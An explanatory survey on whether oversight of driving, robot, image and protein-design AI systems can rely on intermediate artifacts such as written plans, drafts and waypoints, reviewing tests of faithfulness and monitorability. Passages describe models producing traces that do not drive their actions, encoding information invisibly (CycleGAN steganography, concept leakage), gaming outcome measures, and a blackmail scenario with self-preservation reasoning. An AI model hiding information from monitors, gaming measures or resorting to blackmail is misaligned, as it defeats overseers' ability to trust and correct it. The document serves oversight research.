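# Can oversight of non-text AI systems rely on intermediate artifacts rather than internals?

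## What are intermediate artifacts, and how do they differ from a model's internals?

An intermediate artifact is anything an AI system produces before its consequential output, in a form that a person or an outside program can inspect. The consequential output is the one that has effects, such as a car's motion, a finished picture, or a protein sequence that a laboratory then makes. Before producing it, many systems write a plan, draw a rough version, or list the positions they are about to move through. Developers mostly add these steps because they improve the results, but the steps also give an overseer something to read. The overseer may then not need the special tools required to interpret the network's internals, meaning its weights and the values it computes.

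Alpamayo-R1, a driving model from the chip company NVIDIA, provides examples of intermediate artifacts. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model takes images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, and writes a short account of what to do and why, such as one line about slowing for a pedestrian. It then produces 64 waypoints, which are planned future positions of the car a tenth of a second apart. Lower-level controllers steer and brake to follow them.

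To check whether this car will behave safely, someone can read the sentence, plot the waypoints against the pedestrian's path, or examine the activations, which are the values the network computes between the pixels and the waypoints. The waypoints show almost exactly what the car will do, but not why. The activations include whatever produced the path, but no one can read them unaided. The sentence is the easiest of the three to read, but the hardest to interpret. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, call this sort of sentence a "double promise" that the stated reason contributed to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a cause of the slowing, though either claim can be false.

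### How three families of system turn input into output

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motion. *ActPrune* (2026) describes the usual setup for a robot arm, with one camera facing the scene, another on the wrist, and an instruction such as putting a towel in a basket. Each image is divided into patches, and an encoder turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that a language model can process alongside the tokens for words. The model uses all these tokens to predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands for the arm and gripper. The robot often executes only the first part of the chunk before the model processes new images and replans. A plain VLA outputs nothing readable before the chunk, but many newer ones add an intermediate step. *Physical Words* (2026) describes models that reason in language, models that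 predict future camera images, and models that keep their intermediate reasoning in latent vectors. The sentences and predicted images are artifacts, while the latent vectors count as internals because reading them takes further tools.

Diffusion image generators use a network trained to remove noise that engineers have added to pictures. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt. The partly denoised pictures are visible, but they make poor intermediate artifacts. Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain-of-Image Generation* that the network refines the whole picture at once, so no single step corresponds to a decision such as where to put a dog. In their method, a language model first splits the prompt into sub-prompts P₁ to Pₙ. The image model draws the first picture from P₁ and then edits it once for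 each remaining sub-prompt, making picture Iₜ from picture Iₜ₋₁ and instruction Pₜ. An overseer sees the list of instructions before any drawing starts, and then a series of pictures that each add one thing.

Other developers build the steps into the image model itself. *Think in Strokes, Not Pixels* (2026) trains one model to alternate between text and pictures as it plans, sketches, inspects and refines in a cycle. Commercial products do this too. Google's *Image generation with Gemini* lists a default "Thinking" process that refines the composition before generation. According to Google's documentation, as quoted by APIYI, the model also draws interim images to test composition and logic.

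Protein design has had a readable intermediate artifact for longer. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and its function depends heavily on that shape. Designers therefore tend to generate a backbone first (the path of the chain through space, without the side groups that distinguish one amino acid from another) and then look for a sequence that folds into it. Korbeld, Viliuga and Fürst (2026), in *Limitations of the refolding pipeline for de novo protein design*, call this two-step approach the most established one.

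RFdiffusion, a prominent backbone generator, applies diffusion to coordinates. As *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson, Juergens and colleagues, 2023) describes, it starts from random amino-acid positions and orientations. At each of typically 200 steps, the network predicts the finished structure, moves the positions part of the way towards that prediction and adds a little noise. The predictions hardly resemble a protein until the later steps. A second network, ProteinMPNN, then proposes typically eight amino-acid sequences for the finished backbone, and AlphaFold2 predicts the structure of each sequence. A design passes if the prediction has high confidence and lies within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of the intended backbone, and within 1 ångström at any functional site that the designers have specified. The main artifact here is the backbone, which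 a biologist can examine before anyone makes the protein. Some newer systems, such as *SimpleDesign* (2026), generate sequence and structure together, so there is no separate backbone to inspect first.

### Drafts, plans and outputs not yet carried out

We can sort artifacts by what happens to them next. A *draft* is an artifact that the next stage transforms into the output. Protein backbones are drafts, and so are the successive pictures in Chain-of-Image Generation. Much of a draft survives into the output, so an overseer can compare the two to see what changed.

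A *plan* conditions the output without becoming part of it. Alpamayo's sentence is a plan, and so is a list of sub-prompts or a subgoal, which is an intermediate state that a robot should reach on the way to its goal. A subgoal can be a picture, as in PatchWAM, the robot model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), which predicts a future camera frame together with its action chunk. Because the motion contains no part of the sentence or the frame, the link between a plan and the behaviour is much harder to check than the link between a draft and a result.

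The remaining kind is an *output not yet carried out*, such as a car's waypoints or the part of an action chunk that the robot has not reached. *MotorMind* (2026) has a particularly legible version. A general vision-language model proposes a batch of commands of a few types (move, rotate, open or close the gripper), each with a distance or an angle, and a separate controller validates every command before converting it into motion. This kind of artifact is good evidence of what the machine is about to do but little evidence of why. The machine may also replace the output before carrying it out. Alpamayo's waypoints cover about six seconds, and a car that replans several times a second will never drive most of them.

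One system can emit more than one kind of artifact, as Alpamayo does with its sentence and its waypoints. Other classifications go by form. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 171 papers on reasoning in autonomous driving, 130 of which propose methods. It divides the methods into language-based, visual-spatial, latent-dynamic and externalised reasoning, the last of which covers resources such as retrieved memories and tool calls. Classifying by form suits a survey of research, but an artifact's use matters more for oversight because, as the survey notes, a text trace can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

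### Bottlenecks and bypasses

A *bottleneck artifact* is the only input to the next stage, so all information that reaches that stage must pass through it. A *bypass* is a route by which the raw input, or hidden state computed from it, reaches the output without passing through the artifact.

The difference is easy to state in symbols. Write o for the observation, z for the artifact and a for the action. With a bottleneck, the probability of producing a given artifact and action is

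p(z, a | o) = p(z | o) · p(a | z).

With a bypass it is

p(z, a | o) = p(z | o) · p(a | z, o).

Under the first formula, two scenes that yield the same artifact must yield the same distribution of actions, so an overseer who has read z has seen everything the next stage will learn about the scene. The second formula has an extra o, so the action can depend on things that z leaves out, or ignore z altogether. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) writes ordinary reasoning VLAs in the second form. It reserves a chain like the first, with each stage depending only on the one before, for a policy whose reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the action.

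Alpamayo has a wide bypass around its written reasoning. A component called the action expert generates its trajectory. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how, at every layer, the action expert draws on the language model's full cache, which stores the results of processing the images, the prompt, the motion history and the written reasoning. Information about the pedestrian can therefore reach the waypoints through the written sentence, directly from the camera images, or both. ORION, another driving model, answers three rounds of questions about the scene in text. According to Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *VLADriveBench*, it then compresses this reasoning into a single planning token, and the planner works from that token's vector rather than from the words.

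At the other extreme, ProteinMPNN receives only a backbone from RFdiffusion and none of its internals. *ReproBAIT* (2026) specifies the input as the coordinates of four backbone atoms per amino acid, and the output as a sequence. This restricts what ProteinMPNN receives but not what it adds, so inspecting the backbone does not reveal the whole protein. Given the backbones of natural proteins it had not trained on, ProteinMPNN chose the natural amino acid at 50.9% of positions, and the usual practice of sampling eight sequences per backbone assumes that several different ones may fit.

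| System | What an overseer can read | What produces the next result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion, then ProteinMPNN | Backbone | Backbone coordinates alone | Bottleneck |
| Chain-of-Image Generation | Current picture and next instruction | The same picture and instruction | Bottleneck (the two together) |
| MotorMind | Typed commands | The commands, which the controller turns into motion | Bottleneck |
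| Alpamayo | Written reason | The reason plus cached image, prompt and motion data | Bypass |
| ORION | Question-and-answer text | A planning vector from the language model | Bypass |
| PatchWAM | Predicted future frame | The current observation, with frame and action generated together | Bypass |

Whether an artifact is a bottleneck depends on the step in question. Alpamayo's waypoints are close to a bottleneck for the car's motion, but its sentence is not a bottleneck for the waypoints. Each MotorMind proposal combines commands, which determine how the arm moves, with an assessment of the current subgoal and an expected outcome. The assessment may have shaped the choice of commands or may merely accompany it.

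### Reading the internals instead

Where a bypass exists, the obvious alternative is to look inside the network, where there is a lot to examine. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports 27 transformer blocks (repeated processing layers) for vision and 36 for language. With NVIDIA's default encoder, a single camera image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, each with its own activations at each block. Researchers mainly use three tools to interpret these activations.

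A *probe* is a small model that estimates one quantity from the activations, such as the probability that the robot is about to fail. The simplest multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. Probes need little enough compute to run while the robot works, and *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses them for this purpose. Building a probe requires access to the activations and labelled examples, such as episodes marked as successes or failures, so it can detect only what its builder thought to label.

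A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, starts without labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a much sparser list of features and then to rebuild x from that list. *Llama Scope* (2024) gives the standard form:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), and x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x while penalising the total size of the features, so that only a few are active at a time, in the hope that each will represent one recognisable thing. The method began with language models, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extended it to vision networks. It needs a large supply of activations, and someone still has to label the features by working out what they mean. For robot models, *Beyond Task Success* (2026) had people audit a sample of features by hand and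 then trained a classifier to sort the rest. This work doesn't transfer easily between models because, as *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes, an SAE trained on one model produces a feature space specific to that model.

*Steering* changes a model's activations while it runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, found internal directions in VLAs that correspond to concepts such as speed and direction of movement, and changed the robot's behaviour by adjusting them, without retraining. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) did something similar with SAE features in an image generator. Steering requires write access to the network as well as read access, but it provides causal evidence, because if turning up a direction changes the action, the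 two are connected.

Probes lack that assurance. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that probes could decode, with more than 99% accuracy, what a VLA's instruction referred to. It traced the model's trouble to the later pathway that produces actions, which did not use this information properly. So the worry that written reasons may have no bearing on behaviour also applies to information that probes find inside the network.

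### From process supervision to pictures and robots

The idea of overseeing the steps as well as the result is older than any of these models. The research organisation Ought made an influential case for it in AI safety, with the slogan "supervise process, not outcomes". Ought defined process-based systems as ones that break tasks into parts humans can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps, and outcome-based systems as ones that developers optimise end to end and supervise by final results. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues that a capable system trained on outcomes will eventually game whatever measure its trainers use.

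The same essay uses MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, to show that a narrow channel can still be illegible. MuZero has one network that turns observations into a state, another that predicts the next state and a third that evaluates states. Because training optimised all three together for reward, the state passed between them need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, even though the design resembles a readable world model with clean interfaces. Ought also expected steady pressure towards less readable systems, since training end to end nearly always improves the measured score and makes the parts less meaningful. Driving systems had already begun to change in this way. NVIDIA recounts that older systems passed hand-designed representations between separate perception, prediction and planning modules, and that end-to-end networks removed those interfaces. The written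 reason in a driving VLA restores a readable layer, but information can bypass it, which was not possible with the old interfaces.

Language models gained a readable intermediate artifact largely by accident. Reasoning models write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer because this improves their answers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that this gives safety work an unusual opportunity, and offered two reasons why the traces might be informative. The first is necessity. A transformer passes each token up through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down as text and reads it back. Any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must therefore go through the trace. The second is propensity, meaning that models often think out loud even when they don't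 need to.

Necessity makes the trace a bottleneck only for hard reasoning, and it is doubtful how far this applies to robots and vehicles. NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version that outputs only trajectories, and found that adding reasoning improved planning accuracy by up to 12% on challenging cases. A gain of that size suggests that the reasoning text helps, but also that much of driving doesn't depend on it. Other systems produce no text for a chain-of-thought monitor to read. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) gives AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, as an example.

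Since late 2025, researchers have been trying the idea beyond language models. NVIDIA listed run-time safety checks and monitoring among the advantages of written reasoning in cars. Kim and colleagues applied monitorability to image generation and proposed measuring whether a viewer can tell what each step did and whether its effect lasts into the final image. In 2026, the Nguyen, Foutter and Manalu groups each examined how closely the reasons that driving models write relate to how they drive. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes the resulting problem as a chain running from internal computation to trace to monitor and, for systems that act, from reasoning to action. Each added link can fail separately. The original links are not secure either. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026)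 reports growing concern that language models will lose their readable traces.

### The case for artifacts and the case against

Artifacts are attractive mostly for practical reasons. A regulator or a customer can read a plan or a waypoint list without access to the model's weights, and ordinary software can check the waypoints against a map. People will also act on this kind of evidence. An engineer who sees a planned path running through a pedestrian will stop the car, whereas someone must first explain an alarming probe reading. Experience with language models is somewhat encouraging. Korbak and colleagues note that models that exploit a flaw in their task often write in their reasoning trace that they are about to do so.

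The objection to relying on artifacts is that an artifact may describe a decision without affecting it. Foutter and colleagues note that a policy can produce traces that are consistent from start to finish while computing the action without using them. Agreement between the text and the motion cannot rule this out, so researchers alter the artifact and check whether the output changes. Korbak and colleagues add that a harmless-looking trace can create a false sense of safety when the model had no need to write its reasoning down. The objection is strongest for written reasons that the model can bypass and very weak for a list of waypoints, because the car will follow the waypoints whatever the reason for them was.

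## How can anyone tell whether an artifact shaped the final output?

It is easy to alter an artifact and check whether the output changes, but it is also easy to misread the results. This is partly because discussions of oversight tend to treat several properties of artifacts as one, even though an artifact can have some without the others.

### Four properties that come apart

An artifact is *readable* if a person or an outside program can understand it, and *consistent* if it agrees with the output. It has *causal influence* if a different artifact would have led to a different output. It is *monitorable* if an overseer who reads it can predict or detect some behaviour of interest better than one who doesn't.

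An artifact can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a car's screen always displays "driving with care". The message is readable, but it is false whenever the car speeds, has no effect on the driving, and gives no warning. Now suppose a captioning program labels each finished path "left" or "right". The label always matches the path, but it plays no part in producing the path and adds no information to it.

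Suppose instead that the planner does read the label but has learned to turn right on "left" and left on "right". The label then controls the car but describes the wrong turn. If the label were in an undeciphered code, it would still control the car, but nobody could read it. A side program might also print a fault code whenever the camera lens fogs up. If fogged lenses precede most crashes, the code is a valuable warning, even though it describes no manoeuvre and the planner never receives it.

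In real models, too, text can influence the output without necessarily being useful to a monitor. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports that naming the wrong object in a robot's written plan cut one policy's success rate by 20.8 percentage points. In a study from *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, a language model looked for security flaws in code. Removing an internal direction associated with spotting a flaw changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is modest evidence that the model used what it wrote about. A jury of three other language models then graded its analyses, with access to the code, the reasoning trace and the reference answer. The jury matched the human grade 42% of the time, while marking every analysis "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time.

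A second study in the same paper had the opposite result. A monitor could tell when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer, although seven analyses of the internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. But a rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's success is no evidence that the trace helped.

### Faithfulness as full mediation

Foutter and colleagues formally define what it would mean for an action to come *through* a reasoning trace. They start from the bypass formula, in which a policy first produces a trace z from the observation o and then an action a from both. They split the trace into steps z₁ to z_K. In their driving model, the three steps are a description of the scene, a justification, and a named manoeuvre such as "lane keeping".

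The definition uses the notation do(z_k = z′), which means that someone sets step k to z′ by force, whatever the policy would have written. This is different from waiting for the policy to write z′ by itself. Cars that write "turn right" may well turn right, but that could be because the same camera images produced both the words and the turn. Forcing the words breaks this link. Foutter and colleagues call a policy mechanistically faithful if, for every step k and every replacement z′,

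p(a | do(z_k = z′), o, z_<k) = E[ p(a | z_K) ],

where z_<k stands for the earlier steps and the average E runs over the later steps that the policy generates from z′. The observation appears on the left but not on the right. Once someone has overwritten a step, the scene can no longer affect the action except through the new text. If the policy wrote "lane keeping" and someone changes this to "turn right", the car must turn right, even if the camera images favour staying in lane. In the language of causal inference, the trace fully mediates the effect of the scene on the action.

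Because this is hard to check directly, they also define a weaker property that needs no intervention. A judge looks at five pairs: scene and description, description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and path, and justification and path. For each pair (u, v), R(u, v) is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. The consistency of the trace is the product of the five values, so one disagreement makes it 0. By their Proposition 1, every trace scores 1 if the policy is mechanistically faithful and the judge is perfect, so consistency is necessary for faithfulness.

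Consistency between an artifact and the final output isn't sufficient for faithfulness. For example, a driving policy might always write the correct word, "blocked" or "clear", but choose its action directly from the camera, braking if the road is blocked and continuing if it is clear. The word and the action would then match in every trace. But if we forced the word to "clear" while the road was blocked, the car would still brake. Full mediation requires it to continue, as it does whenever it writes "clear" on its own, so the policy isn't faithful.

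A second policy that wrote the same words and chose its action by reading them would produce exactly the same records of scenes, words and actions, so no one could distinguish the two policies from ordinary driving logs, however many they collected.

The necessity half of the result also assumes that whatever links the policy has learned between steps are the semantically correct ones. This assumption rules out cases like the planner that confuses left and right, which satisfies the mediation equation even though an ordinary reader would call its text inconsistent. An inconsistent trace therefore counts against faithfulness only if the policy uses words in roughly their normal sense, which is a reasonable assumption for a model that learned from human text.

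### How the tests work

Full mediation is a pass-or-fail test, and most systems with a bypass will fail it, so experimenters measure how much an artifact affects the final output. Manalu and colleagues have the most careful procedure for measuring this in driving models.

They let the model write its reasoning for a scene s, edit the text, feed it back in, and have the model produce a new path with the images and random seed unchanged. The raw response to an edit T is

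d_T(s) = D(a_T(s), a_self(s)),

where a_self is the path that follows from the model's own text, a_T is the path after the edit, and D measures how far apart they are, for instance as the average distance between matching waypoints. Three of the edits change the meaning. "Mistake" has another language model rewrite the decision, for example by turning a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right. "Negate" does this with a fixed template, and "swap" pastes in a decision from another scene. The other two edits take the meaning away: "filler" substitutes empty tokens of the same length, and "delete" leaves nothing.

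A network may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. So Manalu and colleagues also feed in a paraphrase of the original text and subtract the response to it:

Δ_T(s) = d_T(s) − d_paraphrase(s).

To judge whether the result is large, the researchers divide it by how far the path moves when they blank the model's cameras. This allows comparisons between models, but the divisor depends on how much each model relies on its cameras. A model that drives mostly from its record of recent motion hardly changes its path when the cameras are blanked, and dividing by that small change makes the influence of its text look large.

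Another test edits the camera images instead of the model's written reasoning. Manalu and colleagues take an object that the reasoning names, such as a stopped truck, and erase it from every frame, along with its shadow and reflections. The model then writes new reasoning and plans a new path. If the truck was the reason for the original path, both the text and the path should change. This tests whether the stated cause matters, but not whether the path follows the text, because the model uses the images to produce both.

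With artifacts that have several steps, an experimenter can also cut the process short. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, did this with a robot arm whose model writes a task, a plan, a subtask and other steps before each movement. They forced the model to act after only the first i steps and compared this action A_i with the action A that follows the complete reasoning:

AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁.

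The bars and the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the components of the two actions. Duan and colleagues call this "action faithfulness". A large value suggests that the later steps affect the action, while a value near zero suggests that the action was already fixed by step i.

They found notably low values when the model had written no reasoning, which they attributed to its being built from a model trained to act without any. This makes the measure harder to interpret. If skipping the reasoning changes the action less than stopping it partway does, some of the distance measured after a partway stop may come from the interruption itself, which was not part of the model's training.

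### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A car travelling at 10 metres per second outputs a statement that it will stop for a pedestrian and a planned path that brakes to a halt in four seconds. An experimenter applies each edit and measures how far the path shifts on average over six seconds.

| Change (invented figures) | Displacement | Minus paraphrase | Share of camera effect |
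|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.20 m | – | – |
| Swap | 0.35 m | 0.15 m | 5% |
| Mistake: "the road is clear, keep going" | 0.65 m | 0.45 m | 15% |
| Filler | 0.80 m | 0.60 m | 20% |
| Delete | 0.95 m | 0.75 m | 25% |
| Cameras blanked | 3.00 m | – | 100% |

Empty tokens move the car's path further than the opposite decision does, so the planner seems to depend on having some text in that position but not much on what the text means. The "mistake" row alone could be read as showing that the text steers the car a little.

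The effect looks even smaller when compared with full obedience. A car that fully followed the edited sentence, which described the road as clear, would keep going at 10 metres per second, and its path would differ from the braking path by about 14 metres on average. The measured 0.45 metres is roughly 3% of that. The displacement also has no direction, so these figures don't show whether the edit made the car brake less or harder.

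### What the tests miss

An edit to an artifact may have little effect because the edit was poor, even if the artifact shapes the output. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning of language models placed in a scenario that tempts them to commit blackmail. Sentences written by hand, or taken from other models or other runs, had almost no effect. They often fitted the surrounding text badly, and the models ignored or soon overrode them. When the researchers instead had the model generate many continuations of its own reasoning and picked those with the desired meaning, the effects were much larger, in some cases eliminating the blackmail altogether.

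This casts some doubt on null results from experiments that hand-edit the plans of robots and cars. The same remedy could work there in principle, but a driving model may almost never write "turn right" in a scene where it normally writes "turn left", so there may be no such plans to pick from.

Deleted content can also come back. When Macar and colleagues removed a sentence, the model often made the same point later, so they kept resampling until the idea was gone from the whole trace. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after a few attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision. Sentences that laid out a plan were harder to remove, and removing them affected the decision more. An experimenter who edits one step of a long artifact and lets the system continue needs to take the same precaution. The precaution matters less when the edit replaces the entire text, as with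 Alpamayo.

The filler and delete edits are worth running because even a real effect may come from the presence of text rather than its content. Two of the four driving models that Manalu and colleagues tested behaved much like the invented car in this respect.

Redundancy creates the opposite problem. Suppose a car's planner uses both a sentence the car generated about a pedestrian and direct visual input showing the pedestrian. Deleting the sentence doesn't change what the car does, even though the sentence was true and the planner used it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that its own test, which removes reasoning steps one at a time, would make such a model's reasoning look unused. Safety engineers often want this redundancy. A car that ran over a pedestrian because someone had edited its text would pass the mediation test, but it would be too dangerous to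 put on the road. For a system that acts in the world, a low score may mean either that the explanation didn't affect the output or that the system has a sensible backup, and the test can't distinguish the two.

Finally, these experiments measure averages. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that an intervention can establish how often a factor influences a model's answers, but not whether it influenced a particular one. Someone investigating why a car swerved on one occasion can therefore get, at best, a probability that a given factor contributed.

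### Content that people cannot see

So far we have assumed that an artifact contains only what a reader finds in it. CycleGAN, an image model from 2017, is the best-known counterexample. It consists of two networks trained together, one that turns aerial photographs into street maps and one that turns the maps back into photographs. Training rewards them for producing realistic maps and for recovering the original photograph from the map. A map leaves out roof colours and individual trees, so accurate recovery ought to be impossible.

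In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found that the recovered photographs were nearly identical to the originals. A pattern of black dots on a white roof came back perfectly, although the map showed that area as solid grey. Amplifying the contrast revealed a faint, fine-grained pattern in the grey. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, spoiled the reconstruction almost as badly as any amount of noise could, and so did saving the map as a JPEG. Smooth changes in brightness did little harm, even though they make up most of the visible map. The second network relied much more on the hidden pattern than on the map that people see.

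Nobody intended to hide anything. The training objective required information that a real map doesn't contain, and the two networks learned a way to encode it. Recent work still uses the case as a standard example. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it as a loophole that let the model avoid learning what its designers intended.

The case shows a limit on what a bottleneck can guarantee for oversight. The map was a true bottleneck because the second network received nothing else. Identical maps therefore had to produce the same photograph, but maps that only looked identical could produce different ones. One simple check is to compress or redraw an artifact before passing it on and see whether the output stays the same. Text can be paraphrased for the same purpose. The paraphrase response is therefore worth reporting as well as subtracting, because a car whose path shifts when only the wording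 changes is reacting to something most readers would overlook.

Content can also be hidden without two networks learning together. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of human-named concepts, such as whether a bird has a red wing, and then predicts its answer from those estimates alone. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built one to decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Their data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". The model should therefore have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

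The first stage had learned its concepts before the second was trained, so its training did not reward it for passing on extra information. The leak occurred because its estimates were probabilities. The probability that a digit is a 4 also reflects how much it resembles a 4, which gives information about which digit it is. In another experiment, the answer depended on three independent facts, but the concept list included only two. The true values of those two allowed a score of 0.875, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The concept model, whose two stages were trained together, scored 0.999 because its estimates of the two listed facts also carried information about the third. Rounding the estimates to yes or no helps, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could convey more about the data than expected.

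Researchers have since disagreed about how much leakage matters. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) takes the usual view that leakage makes a model harder to interpret and correct. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and that a model confined to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. He considers leakage benign as long as correcting the concepts still improves the answer. For this to hold, he proposes that the extra channel should contain everything relevant that the concepts omit, and that information about each concept should stay in that concept's own part of the representation.

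In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large damage even when the second of these conditions holds exactly and the first holds as closely as anyone likes. For example, suppose the extra channel records whether the model has misjudged a concept, and the final stage reverses the judgement whenever it has. The model's answers are then right, but if a person who can't see the extra channel corrects the judgement, the final stage reverses the correct value.

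Verghese and colleagues also found that training a model to do well after someone corrects *all* its concepts doesn't reliably prevent its answers from getting worse when someone corrects only a few. Adding a training penalty for corrections that worsen the answer substantially reduced this problem. Testing with only a few corrections seems to me the more practical standard for any editable plan or draft, because a busy overseer wouldn't correct everything.

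Low leakage doesn't prove that an artifact is sound either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four concept models and found almost no leakage in one of them. That model predicts its answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts would not have improved its answer.

### When the task needs the artifact

An overseer might be able to show that a system couldn't have done the job without a particular artifact, instead of testing the artifact's influence case by case. Korbak and colleagues make this necessity argument for reasoning traces, and it extends to other artifacts. If an artifact is the only place where a system can store partial results, some of the work must show up in it.

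This establishes that the work is in the artifact, but not that anyone can read it there. To argue that people can read it, Korbak and colleagues point out that language models learn from human text and so tend to use words as people do. Pictures and lists of coordinates would need a separate argument. CycleGAN, for example, needed its map to rebuild the photograph, but the map held the information in a form that no one could see.

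Necessity is also easier to test than influence, because an experimenter can withhold the artifact and see whether the system still succeeds. But an artifact may be necessary for the task without being necessary for the part an overseer cares about. Bürger and colleagues describe a medical model that must write out unit conversions before it can make a diagnosis. The patient's age can then affect the diagnosis in a single step that doesn't appear in the trace. In their experiments, models needed their traces to reach the right diagnosis, but a factor such as the patient's sex could influence the result with almost no mention in the trace. They expect traces to become dependable only when the factor itself takes many consecutive steps to work through, but they have not yet tested this.

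Korbak and colleagues add that it is an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. Many serious harms from machines that move clearly don't. A self-driving car can hit a pedestrian because it misjudged one distance, without any long calculation that it would have to work through in its written reasons.

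## Do self-driving models follow the reasons they write?

Several research groups applied such tests to driving models in 2026. Some models partly follow their written reasons, and others hardly do. The models whose reasons best match their driving are not the ones whose reasons affect it most.

### Editing the reasons of four models

Manalu and colleagues fed edited reasoning back into four models that connect text to motion in different ways. AutoVLA writes its reasoning, then continues the same sequence with tokens that stand for small movements, so it predicts the movements partly from the words. ORION's planner receives one vector that the model computes from its question-and-answer text. Alpamayo-R1 and the newer Alpamayo 1.5 each write a single sentence, which the action expert receives along with the camera data.

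AutoVLA and ORION planned paths for 799 street scenes from the DriveLM dataset. AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models did the same for 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, a collection of real drives that NVIDIA released. The table shows how far each edit moved the path on average, minus the effect of a paraphrase. Each result is a percentage of the movement caused by blanking the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
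|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

Removing the meaning of the written reasons moved AutoVLA's and ORION's paths much further than changing it. Averaged over both models, the delete and filler edits moved the path by 15.65% of the camera response, while the three edits that change the decision moved it by 3.26%. Rewriting ORION's decision as its opposite had no more effect than rewording it. The second average slightly understates AutoVLA's response, because its path did respond to the "mistake" edit on both datasets. The filler figures also need some caution, because the models' training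 data probably never included a row of meaningless tokens.

Alpamayo 1.5 had the opposite pattern. Deleting its sentence moved the path no further than paraphrasing it did, while the three changes of meaning produced 14.48% to 19.46% of the camera response. This makes sense if the sentence normally repeats what the cameras show, so that deleting it removes little information but a false one contradicts the cameras and changes the path. Alpamayo-R1 was in between. Its path moved in response to "mistake" but hardly to "swap" or "negate", although all three replace the decision, so its response seems to depend on how the false decision is worded.

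Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled even in Alpamayo 1.5, because its largest response is under a fifth of the camera effect. That response was 0.64 metres on average over the path and 2.1 metres at its end. Whether this is small depends on the decision. Fully following a reversed nudge would shift the car by only about a metre, far less than following "keep going" instead of "stop". An average over both kinds of decision therefore can't show how close the model came to fully following the reasoning.

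### Matching the words without following them

The same study checked whether unedited reasons describe the paths that accompany them. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model's text stated a left or right direction, and looked at which side the planned path ended on. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes, and the median endpoints of its "left" and "right" paths were 7.06 metres apart. On PhysicalAI-AV, its path ended on the stated side in 66 of 74 scenes. The results for Alpamayo 1.5 (71 of 155 scenes) and Alpamayo-R1 (59 of 121) were close to chance. For Alpamayo 1.5, the median endpoints of the "left" and "right" paths were 1 centimetre apart. ORION's text stated a direction too rarely to score.

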